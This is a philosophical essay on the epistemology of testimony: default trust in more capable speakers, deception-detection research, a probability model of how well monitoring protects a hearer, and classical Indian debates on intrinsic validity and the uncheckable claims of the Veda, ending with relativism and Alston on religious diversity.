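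The reply is consistent, but it is a large concession. Normal adults know how testimony can fail, so an adult who realises that she has no experience of a certain kind of speaker has the same defeater as Sam. Only information about that kind of speaker will remove it. Perrine accepts that the standard is higher for adults than for children. The only remaining difference from reductionism is that the adult's experience has to let her dismiss the more far-fetched possibilities, but needn't give her a good argument that the speaker is reliable.

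Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, argues that most non-reductionists, including Perrine, Graham, Goldberg and Simion, tacitly rely on background information to explain why a hearer has a default entitlement. He thinks this makes them reductionists after all, because the hearer accepts a statement because it belongs to a type already established as credible. He concludes that only Burge's a priori account avoids this problem.

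The charge seems stronger against Perrine than against Graham or Simion. Perrine says that an adult can dismiss the strange possibilities because of her own experience. Graham and Simion appeal to norms that restrain speakers whether or not the hearer knows about them. A theorist can use background information to explain why default trust works and still not require the hearer to have that information. Burge's argument for sincerity is weakest when the speaker gains by lying.

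#### Unfamiliar or superior?

The diary case gets its force from the alien's unfamiliarity, not her superior knowledge, even though anyone who has crossed space probably knows more science than Sam. If the visitors were dim and had arrived by accident, Sam would still have no idea whether they wrote diaries or fiction. But if a leading tiger biologist dropped her field notebook, Sam could sensibly believe what she wrote, although she knows far more about tigers than he does, because he knows roughly what people put in field notebooks. Perrine's variation with the unseen author also supports this. The alien is as capable as before, but the case against believing her disappears once Sam takes her for a human being.

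So Lackey's case isn't direct evidence against default trust in a more capable speaker. Most human experts are more capable than their hearers but aren't unfamiliar to them in this way. A patient who knows no oncology still knows that hospitals employ oncologists to treat cancer and that oncologists can lose their jobs for lying about it.

However, an informant can stay unfamiliar for longer if it is more capable than the hearer. If the aliens were roughly Sam's equals, he could live among them, catch some of them lying and gradually learn when to believe them. But he might spend years among much cleverer aliens without discovering how often they deceived him. He would get used to them, but he wouldn't gain the knowledge that makes it reasonable to trust human strangers.

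### What the hearer must contribute

Some non-reductionists have answered the gullibility objection by requiring more of the hearer. In Goldberg's example, Polyanna always thinks the best of people and never considers that anyone might be lying or mistaken. Erika tells her something, and Polyanna believes it. Polyanna has no reason to doubt Erika, but she would have believed her even if there had been one. Goldberg says Polyanna's belief is unjustified.

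Goldberg and David Henderson therefore require a hearer to be sensitive to defeaters. She needn't search for evidence against the speaker, but she would notice and respond to any that was present. This is milder than Fricker's demand that a hearer always assess the speaker critically. Goldberg says much of this monitoring can be unconscious. The hearer's mind compares each new statement with what she already believes, and a conflict prompts her to think again.

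This requirement deals with Polyanna, but it gives less protection when the speaker knows much more than the hearer. Someone who has never studied topology has almost no beliefs for a false theorem to conflict with. She passes Goldberg and Henderson's test because she would have noticed a warning sign if she could recognise it, but she would see no such sign in a false theorem.

On Lackey's in-between position, "it takes two to tango". The speaker's reliability connects the belief to the truth, and the hearer's positive reasons make it rational to rely on the speaker. The hearer's reasons can be fairly weak because they don't have to justify the belief by themselves. Sam doesn't meet the hearer's condition because he has no reason to rely on an alien, even though the alien is reliable. Fricker has also defended a mixed view, on which adults need positive reasons but young children don't.

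Lackey's view handles a large gap in ability better than a test of sensitivity alone, because it still requires the speaker to be reliable when the hearer can't find fault. To meet the hearer's side of the requirement, a patient only has to know in a general way that doctors are trained and supervised. But if her doctor is careless, his testimony doesn't justify her belief, and she may have no way of finding this out.

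### How well people detect lies

How well monitoring protects hearers is partly an empirical question. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 published and unpublished documents reporting studies in which people tried to tell lies from truths. The studies covered 4,435 speakers and 24,483 judges, with the judges divided into 384 separate samples. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages, each from a different speaker and lasting a little under a minute. Usually half the messages were lies. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges already knew the speakers, had special training or used aids such as a polygraph.

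On average the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. They correctly classified 61 per cent of the truths but only 48 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Results for individual samples ranged from 31 to 73 per cent. Bond and DePaulo think the ability has some value, since its effect is about average in size for social psychology, but they conclude that many lies are undetectable to someone judging in real time without help. In a later analysis of individual scores, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, they found that experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

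These results contradict the common belief that liars are easy to catch because they give themselves away through visible signs. Graham writes in *Deception detection research* that several prominent philosophers have built this assumption into their accounts of testimony, and he argues that the research has refuted it.

Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber use such findings against reductionism. If a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker, and must get them by monitoring the speaker for signs of dishonesty, she will seldom have good ones. Reductionists would then have to say that people know much less from testimony than they appear to. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, accepts a version of Fricker's argument that positive reasons are necessary, but denies her claim that monitoring can supply them. He ends up with a pessimistic view of testimony rather than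 a rejection of reductionism, though he softens the pessimism somewhat because of research on how people discover lies outside the laboratory.

A defender of monitoring could say that the experiments contain too many lies. Timothy Levine and colleagues tested this idea in 1999. Two students recorded six true and six false statements, and the researchers edited the recordings into sequences in which 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the statements were true. As predicted, judges were most accurate with the most honest sequence and least accurate with the least honest one. But someone who believed every statement would have shown the same pattern, scoring 75, 50 and 25 per cent. Michaelian infers that blind trust is reliable wherever speakers are honest enough for monitoring to be reliable.

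Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, explains this with a jar holding 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. A person who wants mostly red marbles can draw them blindfolded. Herbert concludes that if reliability is all that matters, monitoring is redundant among honest speakers. He also points out that the experiments test whether people can spot a liar from his voice and behaviour, but hardly test whether they can notice that a claim conflicts with what they already know.

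#### Epistemic vigilance

Supporters of what Dan Sperber and colleagues call "epistemic vigilance" think that this second kind of check is people's main protection against being misinformed. Sperber argues that humans have evolved mental mechanisms that reduce this risk. Mercier (2017) reviews experiments suggesting that people compare messages with their background beliefs, trust a source according to its competence and goodwill, and evaluate the arguments they hear. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research showing that people are good at tracking who has been accurate, and work by Paul Harris showing that children develop this skill very early. Harris and colleagues have also argued directly against the pessimism of Michaelian and Shieber. *How online misinformation works* (2025) describes vigilance as fallible, but effective enough for people together to detect a good proportion of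 lies and mistakes in the long run.

According to an article on the website Big Think, Shieber accepts that people are vigilant but doubts that their vigilance is aimed at the truth, because they are poor at detecting deception. Michaelian replies to Sperber in *The Evolution of Testimony* that communication is reliable more because speakers are honest than because hearers are vigilant.

Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different abilities. A person may be unable to read a liar's face and still be good at rejecting implausible claims or avoiding people who have misled her before. The research on vigilance therefore gives some support to Goldberg and Henderson's requirement when speaker and hearer are equally capable. But a hearer much less capable than the speaker may lack the background beliefs and the understanding of the arguments that these checks require. She can still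 judge his competence and goodwill, but then she is assessing him, not the claim. His past accuracy helps her only if she was able to establish it and it carries over to what he is telling her now.

### How much a lack of doubt is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects the hearer. Suppose a speaker is right with probability *r* and the hearer notices a false claim with probability *d*. For simplicity, suppose also that she never suspects a true one.

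Take a speaker who is right 60 per cent of the time, so that 60 of his 100 claims are true and 40 are false. A well-informed hearer who notices 80 per cent of false claims will catch 32 of them. The other 68 claims give her no reason for doubt, and 60 of those are true, so a claim that passes her test has a probability of 60/68, or about 0.88, of being true. A hearer who notices only 5 per cent of false claims will catch two. This leaves her with 98 claims that seem fine, and the probability that any one of them is true is 60/98, or about 0.61. In general, the probability that a claim is true when the hearer has noticed nothing wrong is

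r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − d)).

| | Hearer notices 80% of false claims | Hearer notices 5% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is right 60% of the time | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Speaker is right 90% of the time | 0.98 | 0.90 |

For a well-informed hearer, having no reason to doubt a claim is strong evidence that it is true. It multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − *d*), which is 5 when *d* is 0.8. Here *d* is the hearer's chance of noticing a false claim. A less informed hearer's odds are multiplied by only about 1.05, so her final probability is almost the same as the speaker's rate of being right, whether that is 60 or 90 per cent.

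Real hearers sometimes doubt true statements, and these false alarms make an absence of doubt less informative. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo collected, judges believed about 61 per cent of truths and 52 per cent of lies. If a hearer had exactly these rates, believing a speaker would multiply the odds that the speaker was honest by about 1.17. A probability of 0.6 would rise to 0.64, and one of 0.9 to 0.91.

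The table also shows why it can make sense to consult someone whose mistakes one can't detect. A hearer who switches from a mediocre informant she can check to an excellent one she can't loses nearly all her protection but still does slightly better, going from 0.88 to 0.90. This holds only if the new informant's greater ability makes what he *says* true more often. If he knows the truth and has a reason to hide it, his ability may lower both *r* and *d*. He could also save his lies for subjects on which the hearer notices least, so *d* would be lower for his lies than for mistakes in general.

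When the gap is wide, then, the hearer's chances of being right depend almost entirely on how reliable the speaker actually is. Philosophers draw different conclusions from this, depending on whether they think justification can depend on facts the hearer has no access to. Externalists think it can. Reliabilists, who are one kind of externalist, will say that a hearer who believes a speaker with *r* = 0.9 may well be justified, even if she could never have detected his errors. Herbert accepts that on this view even Polyanna could gain knowledge in a sufficiently honest community. He grants that monitoring might make her beliefs more reliable but denies that she needs it, just as a person can know the answer to a sum she did in her head even though a calculator would have been more reliable. With *r* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.05, monitoring improves the hearer's chances of being right by less than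 half a percentage point. But if the speaker were right only 60 per cent of the time, the same hearer would probably not be justified, though everything would seem the same to her.

Internalists think justification depends only on what is accessible to the hearer, so they must give both hearers the same verdict. Those who think an assertion is itself a reason for belief can say that both are justified, but then justification is little indication of whether the speaker is reliable. A stricter internalist will ask the hearer to consider how much her lack of doubt supports her belief. If she realises she would have missed almost any error, she shouldn't count her failure to notice one as evidence that there was none. This doesn't give her a defeater, because a patient who can't spot a surgeon's mistakes hasn't learned that he makes many. But her confidence in him has to come from elsewhere,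 such as his training, his motives or the colleagues who can see his work. The stricter internalist therefore ends up close to Positive Reasons, or at least to Lackey's weaker version of it.

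## Can testimony stand until falsified if nobody can falsify it?

A hearer who could never have noticed an error learns nothing from not having noticed one. Philosophers in classical India argued about an extreme case of this problem, claims about what happens after death. Nobody alive, however well informed, could notice a mistake in such claims.

The claims came from the Veda, a large body of Sanskrit texts, much of it prescribing rituals. The oldest texts date from about 1200 BCE. The Mīmāṃsā school interpreted the Veda and held that people could learn about their highest good only from it. The Nyāya school studied the sources of knowledge and accepted the Veda on the authority of whoever composed it. Their Buddhist opponents rejected the Veda. From the sixth century they recognised only perception and inference as basic sources of knowledge, so in their view a hearer needed evidence that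 a statement was reliable before she could learn from it.

### Śabara on the promise of heaven

Śabara, a Mīmāṃsā philosopher of about 400 CE, wanted to show that people could reasonably act on Vedic injunctions. The standard example is "one desirous of heaven should perform the agnihotra sacrifice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila* gives his argument, which is roughly as follows.

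1. A sentence that someone understands produces a cognition in her, meaning an episode of awareness with some content.
2. If the cognition is doubtful, she may disregard the sentence.
3. If the cognition is clear and definite, she may act on it unless something shows that it is false.
4. The injunction about heaven is clear. To show that it is false, someone would have to know of a person who performed the sacrifice and did not go to heaven.
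5. Nobody knows this, so she may act on the injunction.

Mīmāṃsā philosophers also answered the objection that nobody had seen heaven. They argued that the good the Veda describes always lies in the future, and the senses perceive only what is present. They thought that only language could give people knowledge of such things, so it made no sense to demand that perception confirm what the Veda says about them.

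Even so, most readers will feel that Śabara still needs a reason to think that a clear statement deserves belief. A sentence telling people who want heaven never to perform the agnihotra would be just as clear, and nobody could show that it was false either.

### Kumārila's regress argument

In the seventh century, Kumārila Bhaṭṭa tried to give that reason with an argument about all cognitions, including ordinary perception. He asked whether a cognition is valid (a reliable guide to the truth) because of itself or because of something else.

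Suppose a woman's cognition of a jar doesn't count as valid until another cognition certifies it, such as the knowledge that her eyes are healthy. That second cognition would need a third to certify it, and so on without end. Kumārila's commentators liked to say that if everyone had to wait for certification, "the whole world would be blind". If the series does stop, it stops at a cognition that counts as valid without being certified, and Kumārila asks why the first one shouldn't have counted in the same way.

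Kumārila concluded that validity is intrinsic (*svataḥ prāmāṇya*), meaning that a cognition counts as justified by itself until another overrides it. He allowed two kinds of override. A later cognition may reveal that the object is different, as when someone picks up what looked like silver and finds mother-of-pearl, or it may reveal a defect in the first cognition's cause, such as an eye disease. These correspond closely to the rebutting and undercutting defeaters that Pollock distinguished some thirteen centuries later.

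An overriding cognition can be overridden in turn, and then the original one counts again. Kumārila expected such disputes to settle after three or four cognitions. He also held that nobody should suspect a defect without specific evidence of one, so the mere fact that people are sometimes wrong isn't a reason for doubt. His view is therefore close to Presumptive Right, but it also covers everything people seem to perceive or understand, in addition to what others tell them.

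According to Shah's *Indian Logic Part 02*, the later Nyāya philosopher Jayanta Bhaṭṭa remarked that Mīmāṃsā raised this question only to explain the authority of verbal testimony. He was probably right about the motive, but the regress argument has no premise about the Veda and has to be judged separately from that motive.

#### The jar that carries water

Buddhists in the tradition of the seventh-century philosopher Dharmakīrti thought that some cognitions could certify others. People sometimes seem to see a jar when there isn't one, so the appearance alone can't show that the jar is real. But if someone carries water in the jar, that practical success shows that it is real.

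Kumārila answered that the experience of carrying water is just another cognition, since one can dream of carrying water as easily as of a jar. If the Buddhist accepts the second experience without testing it, he has no principled reason to refuse the first.

This reply shows that practical success can't be a foundation for everything else, but it doesn't show that success adds nothing. Kumārila himself accepted that if the jar turned out not to hold water, this would override the belief that it was a jar. If failing a test would count against a belief, passing it must count at least slightly in the belief's favour. Suppose 90 of every 100 things that look like jars at dusk are jars, and the other ten are solid lumps of clay. Someone who sees one of these things and takes it for a jar has a 90 per cent chance of being right. Once she has carried water home in it, she can be almost certain.

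Kumārila would not have accepted this, because he treated a cognition as either justified or not, and denied that later confirmation makes it more valid. But if justification comes in degrees, someone's belief that a jar exists is better supported after she has used the jar than when she has only glimpsed it, whereas belief in a promise of heaven can never gain that further support.

### Are all cognitions valid, or only true ones?

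Kumārila wrote that a cognition is valid simply because it is a cognition. This seems to make mistaken cognitions valid too, and his commentators disagreed about what he meant.

Uṃveka, who wrote in about 700, took validity to be truth. Someone who mistakes mother-of-pearl for silver has a cognition just as much as someone looking at real silver, so a cognition can't be valid just because it is a cognition. On his reading, only true cognitions are intrinsically valid. Their truth comes from the same causes that produce them, which need no special virtue, and falsehood comes from a defect.

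In the eleventh century, Pārthasārathimiśra objected that this didn't fit Kumārila's account of overriding, in which a later cognition removes the validity of an earlier one. The belief about silver was false from the start, so finding the mother-of-pearl can't have removed its truth. He concluded that every clear cognition *appears* valid of itself, and that a later discovery removes this appearance. On the interpretation favoured in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this means that all clear cognitions confer justification, including ones that turn out to be false. Pārthasārathimiśra also pointed out that a doctrine restricted to cognitions already known to be true would be no use in defending the Veda, because the Veda's opponents didn't accept that it was true.

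Uṃveka thought a reasonable person accepts any definite cognition unless she has specific grounds for doubt. Some modern scholars have complained that his reading would require a person to investigate a cognition's causes before trusting it, which would bring back the regress. McCrea (2018), in *Justification, Credibility and Truth*, shows that Uṃveka explicitly denied that this investigation is needed. Uṃveka and Pārthasārathimiśra therefore give a hearer the same practical advice, and disagree mainly about whether Kumārila's "validity" refers to a cognition's truth or to its appearance of truth.

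McCrea prefers the reading of a third commentator, Sucaritamiśra, who takes validity to be only a cognition's power to convince someone that things are a certain way. On this reading, the cognition of silver really is valid until the person discovers that the object is mother-of-pearl, and only then becomes invalid.

The three readings differ on claims that nobody can ever check. For Uṃveka, the promise of heaven is valid only if it is true, and nobody on earth can find out whether it is. For Pārthasārathimiśra, a hearer may be entitled to believe it and still be wrong for her whole life. Sucaritamiśra's reading suits a defender of the Veda best, because a convincing claim that nobody can override stays valid. But it is the least informative, since McCrea argues that it leaves no room for any truth beyond what is currently unfalsified. On this reading, someone deciding whether to pay for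 a sacrifice can learn that the promise of heaven is valid without learning whether the sacrifice will get her there.

### A text with no author

Intrinsic validity gives the Veda only the same provisional standing as any other clear statement. To give it unique authority, Mīmāṃsā philosophers added the claim that nobody composed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this claim is logically independent of intrinsic validity.

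Ordinary testimony can go wrong because of the speaker, who may lie, misperceive or draw a bad inference. Mīmāṃsā philosophers held that language itself has no such limits because it has always existed. Kumārila asked how anyone could have given the first word its meaning, since a person can tell someone to call an animal a "cow" only if the listener already understands that words mean things. He concluded that language had no beginning, and the school held that the Veda had none either.

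If the Veda has no author, nobody can undercut it by showing that its author was dishonest or mistaken. Nobody can rebut it by observation either, because its injunctions concern results that can't be perceived. Both of Kumārila's ways of overriding a cognition are therefore unavailable, so the initial justification is permanent.

This is not an argument for trusting a superior speaker. Freschi (2017), in *There is only "Philosophy"*, notes that the word "testimony" hardly fits the Mīmāṃsā view, because the view doesn't need a witness. Kataoka, in *A Post-Kumārila Argument about Omniscience*, describes how Kumārila attacked Buddhists who claimed that the Buddha's teaching was authoritative because an omniscient being had composed it. Kumārila held that any person has a limited point of view, and that what a person says is always open to doubts about that person.

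The followers of Prabhākara, another major Mīmāṃsā philosopher, went further. According to Freschi, they thought that suspicions about a human speaker interrupt language's natural power to inform, so the hearer must first infer that the speaker is reliable. They were in effect reductionists about ordinary conversation, and reserved default acceptance for a text they believed had no author.

Removing the author also removes the usual explanation of why a statement would be true. Suppose the wind blows sand into marks that happen to read "water behind the hill". A traveller can't suspect the wind of lying, but she has no reason to expect water either. A defender of the Veda could answer, following Uṃveka, that truth needs only the absence of defects. This is plausible for eyesight, because healthy eyes respond to what is in front of them, but much less plausible for sentences. If nobody wrote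 a sentence, nobody introduced a mistake into it, but the same would be true of an authorless sentence that contradicted it.

### Trustworthy speakers and successful medicine

Nyāya philosophers explained the truth of testimony by the speaker's qualities. Their founding text, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, defines testimony as the assertion of a trustworthy person. Vātsyāyana, its first known commentator, explained that such a person knows the matter directly and wants to communicate it faithfully. Picascia (2023) points out in *Our epistemic dependence on others* that these philosophers defined sources of knowledge by their success. To them, a false statement therefore didn't count as testimony.

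In Nyāya, a hearer can gain knowledge from a trustworthy speaker without knowing that the speaker is trustworthy. Uddyotakara, in the sixth century, and later Jayanta distinguished knowing something from confirming that one knows it. If a trustworthy person says that there is a river ahead, a traveller who understands him and has no evidence to the contrary knows that there is a river. If she later checks his record, she confirms that she already knew. This makes Nyāya similar to the modern externalist accounts on which knowledge from testimony depends mainly on the speaker's actual reliability.

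The Nyāya view, applied to the Veda, is a clear case of trust in a superior speaker. The ancient sages supposedly knew things that ordinary people couldn't find out. In the translation reproduced by ombhurbhuva (2020), a blog, they were reliable because they perceived truths intuitively, had "great kindness for living beings" and wanted to share what they knew. Their kindness matters because a sage with enough knowledge could deceive people without any risk of discovery. But an ordinary hearer, centuries later, needs some reason to think the sages had these qualities.

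The *Nyāya-sūtra* offers one, in an argument from medicine.

1. Certain spells counteract poison, and the medical texts prescribe remedies that work.
2. They work because their authors were reliable.
3. The same sages were the authors of the Veda.
4. So the Veda is reliable too, including the parts about heaven.

Vātsyāyana added that some Vedic rituals, such as a sacrifice for someone who wants to acquire a village, have visible results. Other Nyāya authors attributed the Veda to God. Freschi reports that they argued for its author's omniscience by claiming that he had also uttered the medical texts, which people could test.

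This argument at least starts from something a hearer can observe. Its third premise is weak, since anyone outside the tradition can deny that the same people wrote both sets of texts. The inference from medicine to heaven is a bigger problem. Even someone with excellent judgement may have needed to watch patients recover or die to learn which snakebite remedies work, and he couldn't have learned about heaven that way.

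#### Dharmakīrti's objection

The sixth-century Buddhist philosopher Dignāga accepted a similar inference. In Helmut Krasser's reconstruction, which Picascia follows, Dignāga held that credible people's statements are equally reliable about things a hearer can check and things she can't. If someone has proved credible about things she can check, she can infer that he is also right about things she can't.

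Dharmakīrti, his most famous commentator, rejected this. He argued that a speaker's honesty depends on mental qualities, which nobody can see. The speaker's behaviour is poor evidence for them, because people can act sincere whenever they have a motive to. Past success doesn't prove that he is right this time either, since people who are trustworthy in some situations go wrong in others. Unless the hearer can verify a statement in some other way, she can infer from it only what the speaker intended to express.

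This objection is too strict as a general rule. If a friend has been right about the trains a hundred times, the hearer has good evidence that he will be right tomorrow, even though she can't rule out a lie. The objection is stronger against a speaker who wants people to believe him about heaven. Whether or not he is honest about heaven, which nobody can check, he has every reason to be right first about things people can check, such as snakebites.

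Dharmakīrti applied his conclusion to Buddhist scripture as well. In his view, it isn't a source of knowledge about wholly inaccessible matters, since nobody can verify its claims about them. But he held action to a lower standard than belief. He thought that rational people may act on a scripture they have examined critically, because they have no other way to pursue religious goals.

Picascia raises a problem for this separation. Buddhists and Nyāya philosophers agreed that successful action depends on knowledge, yet people constantly succeed by acting on what others tell them without checking. If unchecked testimony doesn't give them knowledge, Buddhists have to explain their success in some other way. This is a fair objection for testimony about directions or medicines, but it doesn't apply to testimony about heaven, because nobody has seen whether the people who acted on scripture got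 there.

### Jayanta's patient and the price of a sacrifice

Jayanta, who lived in the late ninth century, gave the most useful account of why the everyday case differs from the religious one. In one of his examples, a sick man has no independent evidence that the medicine his doctor prescribed will work. If he refuses to take it until he has some, he will stay ill for longer, and if everyone did this, people would be ill more often. In another example, a student opens an unfamiliar book and reads an account of its subject and purpose. If she waited for proof that the account was accurate, she would never study anything. But if she reads on, she will know within a few days whether the book is worth her time.

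Jayanta concluded that people may act on everyday testimony without confirming it, as long as they have no specific reason for doubt. Experience will soon show them whether it was true. He even said it was best, for such matters, to leave undecided whether validity is intrinsic. Shah calls this modesty deceptive, because Jayanta then argued at length against Kumārila's account of perception.

Jayanta treats supersensuous matters, those beyond the reach of the senses, differently. A Vedic sacrifice takes a great deal of money and effort, philosophers dispute whether it works, and the person who pays for it may never see any result. He therefore thinks it is irrational to perform one without first establishing that the Veda is valid. He believes this can be done, but only by showing that the Veda came from a trustworthy author.

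Jayanta's distinction doesn't depend on how much more the speaker knows than the hearer. The doctor is far more capable than his patient, who doesn't know why the medicine should work. According to Jayanta, she can still rely on him by default because the outcome will provide some evidence. The test is imperfect, since people also recover from useless treatments, but it improves when many patients take the same medicine and compare results. A treatment meant to prevent an illness thirty years from now is closer to the sacrifice, because the patient has to pay for it now and may never find out whether it made any difference.

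Jayanta's rule also requires the most confirmation for the claims that are hardest to confirm. If the only evidence of the author's reliability is that his medicines work, the person paying for a sacrifice again has to infer that the author is right about heaven because he is right about snakebites.

### Does survival count as evidence?

If nobody can detect a falsehood, the hearer's chance of noticing one (*d* in the earlier formula) is zero, and a claim that seems fine to her is only as likely to be true as any other claim from the same speaker. It makes no difference how many people have tried to refute the claim or how many centuries have passed. Nobody has refuted the promise of heaven since Śabara's time, but this is no evidence for it, because nobody could have refuted it even if it were false.

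When people accept testimony by default, the accuracy of their beliefs over time also depends on whether they can discover their errors. Suppose a person accepts 100 everyday claims, of which 80 are true, and each year discovers half of her remaining errors. After three years she will have only two or three false beliefs left, and about 97 per cent of the claims she still believes will be true. If she accepts 100 claims about the afterlife from an equally reliable source, she can't discover which are false, so still only 80 per cent will be true after thirty years. If the source was right only one time in five, she will keep 80 false beliefs for the rest of her life. Default acceptance is fairly safe in everyday matters partly because people can later discover and correct their errors.

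Kumārila has a good reply to the first of these points. He thought a cognition was justified from the moment it arose, and never claimed that going unrefuted made it more valid. But the case for the Veda then rests on that initial justification, which any clear statement has. A person who hears two sages make opposite promises about the same sacrifice can't rely on both. If the conflict leaves her in doubt, she loses her right to believe either promise, and no later observation can restore it. Her right to believe an uncheckable claim may therefore last only until somebody contradicts it, a problem that also arises between rival scriptures.

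The regress argument doesn't remove this weakness. It shows that people must accept some cognitions without certifying them, or they could never begin. It doesn't follow that they should accept every kind of claim this way. A person can trust her eyes and memory from the start, use them to learn which kinds of statement tend to be right, and then ask for more support when someone tells her about heaven.

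Most expert claims can be checked by someone, even if a particular hearer can't check them, unlike the promise of heaven. Someone who knows no mathematics can't find an error in a long proof, so her failure to find one is no evidence that the proof is correct. If capable mathematicians have spent fifty years looking for an error, their failure is good evidence, and she can rely on it without understanding a line. It would be much weaker evidence if they had never read the proof, or if none of them could follow it. If none could follow it, the lack of a known error would support the claim as little as the lack of a refutation supports the promise about the sacrifice. She might still act on the claim for Dharmakīrti's reason, that she has no better way to get what she wants, but she would have to decide how much she was willing to lose if it was false.

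## Does default acceptance lead to relativism?

Someone who hears two sages make opposite promises about the same sacrifice can't believe both. But suppose each sage has followers who have never heard of the other. Under Presumptive Right, both groups may believe what they hear, although one of them is wrong. A critic can argue from cases like this that default acceptance leads to epistemic relativism, the view that whether a belief is justified depends on a community's standards, with no further fact about which standards are right.

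### Two towns and two historians

The objection is easier to assess with an example that doesn't involve religion. Ana lives in Upton, and Ben lives in Overton, on the other side of a mountain range. Each town has one historian, the only person there who can read the old Latin charters.

1. Upton's historian tells Ana that Upton is the older town. Overton's historian tells Ben that Overton is.
2. Neither Ana nor Ben has heard from the other town or has any other reason for doubt.
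3. Under Presumptive Right, both are justified in believing what they heard.
4. The two beliefs can't both be true.
5. Presumptive Right treats Ana and Ben alike, so it gives nobody a way to choose between their beliefs.
6. So beliefs are justified only relative to a community, and there is no further fact about which community is right.

This argument is a reconstruction from several debates. Martin Kusch and Paul Boghossian argue about whole systems of rules for forming beliefs, William Alston wrote about religious experience, and Elisa Freschi discusses conflicting scriptures. In those discussions, none of them uses the argument in this form against Presumptive Right.

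A non-reductionist has to accept the first five steps, but the sixth doesn't follow from them. The sixth is also easy to confuse with two other conclusions, one much weaker and one stronger.

#### Justification varies with evidence

The weaker conclusion is that two people can be justified in believing different things because they have different evidence. Alston (1994), in *Response to Critics*, gives an example involving testimony. If Jim and Susie have told him that they are getting divorced, he is justified in believing it, while someone they haven't told is not.

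Reductionists also accept that two people can be justified in holding conflicting beliefs. Ana might have dug where her historian said old walls lay and found them in forty places, and Ben might have done the same in Overton. Both would then have positive reasons to trust their historians, and their beliefs would still conflict. Such conflicts can therefore arise without default acceptance, though it makes them more common by also justifying people who haven't done any digging.

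#### No fact about which standards are right

In *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism*, Kusch sets out an argument for relativism about justification. Boghossian, who opposes relativism, built the argument from Richard Rorty's remarks about Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine. According to Rorty, Bellarmine took the Bible to be better evidence about the heavens than a telescope, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to show that Galileo's standards were superior. (Kusch notes that the real Bellarmine did look through a telescope, and was willing to reconsider his reading of Scripture if someone proved that the earth moves.) The argument goes roughly like this.

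1. If there are absolute facts about what justifies what, people must be able to form justified beliefs about them.
2. They can't, because anyone defending a system of standards has to use that system, and its rivals can defend theirs in the same way.
3. So there are no such absolute facts.
4. If there are none, relativism about justification is true.

Ana and Ben have the same standard, so their case doesn't support this argument, which depends on a difference in standards. Each believes an informant unless there is a reason not to, and they differ only in what they have heard. A non-reductionist who thinks Presumptive Right is correct for everybody already denies that all standards are local.

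One could change the story so that Upton settles such questions by charters and Overton by a seer's dreams. Boghossian would then ask why Overton trusts the seer. If the elders say that her dreams have often come true, Overton relies on testimony and observation, as Upton does, and the two towns can argue about whether the dreams did come true. He makes the same point about Bellarmine, who presumably had ordinary reasons for thinking that the Bible was God's word. Kusch disagrees, because the prophets in the Bible simply believe God when he speaks to them, and the Bible encourages its readers to do the same. But even if the two towns have different fundamental standards, relativism still needs the premises that absolute facts about justification would have to be discoverable and that nobody can discover them by using their own standards.

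#### Truth is relative

The strongest conclusion is that "Upton is older" is true for Upton and false for Overton. This would need the further premise that whatever a community is justified in believing is true for that community. Kusch points out that Rorty doesn't go this far. Rorty is a relativist only about justification, and he accepts that the heavens are as Copernicus described them.

This conclusion contradicts the objection's own step 4, that the two beliefs can't both be true. If each belief is true for the town that holds it, Ana and Ben don't really disagree, and nobody needs a way to choose between the beliefs.

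### Rival scriptures

Freschi (2012) translates a passage in which Jayanta asks whether the Vedas alone are valid or whether the same reasoning extends to all other sacred texts. If it does, he warns, they will all turn out to be false, since they contradict each other. Under intrinsic validity, a clear cognition counts as justified until another overrides it. This makes Jayanta's question hard to avoid, because a Buddhist discourse can be as clear as a Vedic injunction.

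Jayanta's warning goes too far. If one text says that a sacrifice leads to heaven and another says that it doesn't, one of them is right, even if no reader can tell which.

Freschi describes an answer from the Advaita Vedānta school: all such statements are relatively valid, but only one's own position is ultimately valid. This comes close to relativism about truth, but exempts the person proposing it. She doubts that the followers of other schools would be content to be "just relatively true". She also says that relativism was hardly an option for classical Indian philosophers and that she is using their terms to think about a current problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these schools as debating one another under shared standards of rationality. They could therefore disagree for centuries about which texts to trust without concluding that there was no fact of the matter.

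### Alston on religious diversity

In *Perceiving God* (1991), Alston defended something like default entitlement for religious experience. He called an established way of forming beliefs a "doxastic practice". Sense perception is one, and nobody can show it is reliable without relying on the senses at some point. In *The Argument for Practical Rationality*, Alvin Plantinga quotes Alston's conclusion that it is rational to take part in any socially established practice unless there is sufficient reason to think it unreliable or otherwise disqualified. Alston applied this to the Christian practice of forming beliefs about God from apparent experiences of him.

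Other religions also have established practices, and these produce beliefs that conflict with Christian ones. Alston called this the most serious difficulty for his position and said he was least satisfied with his answer to it. He answered that a disagreement weakens each side's position less when there is no neutral way to settle it. If two drivers disagree about whether a traffic light was red, and a camera recorded it, they should wait for the recording. A Christian and a Buddhist have nothing comparable to wait for, so each has less reason to suspend judgement.

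Richard Gale found this "wildly implausible", and he seems to be right. Having nothing to wait for removes one reason to suspend judgement, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to think her own side is correct. If ten communities with incompatible practices each take Alston's advice to hold firm, at least nine of them will be holding firm to something false.

J. L. Schellenberg makes a more formal objection. A Christian who believes something about God knows that, if she is right, a Buddhist who contradicts her is wrong. So she needs justification for thinking the Buddhist is wrong, and by Alston's account she has none that doesn't depend on her Christian practice. Schellenberg concludes that she loses her justification for the original belief. Alston replies that if her belief is justified, it also justifies her in rejecting whatever contradicts it. He admits he can't assume that her belief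 is justified, but says Schellenberg can't assume the opposite either.

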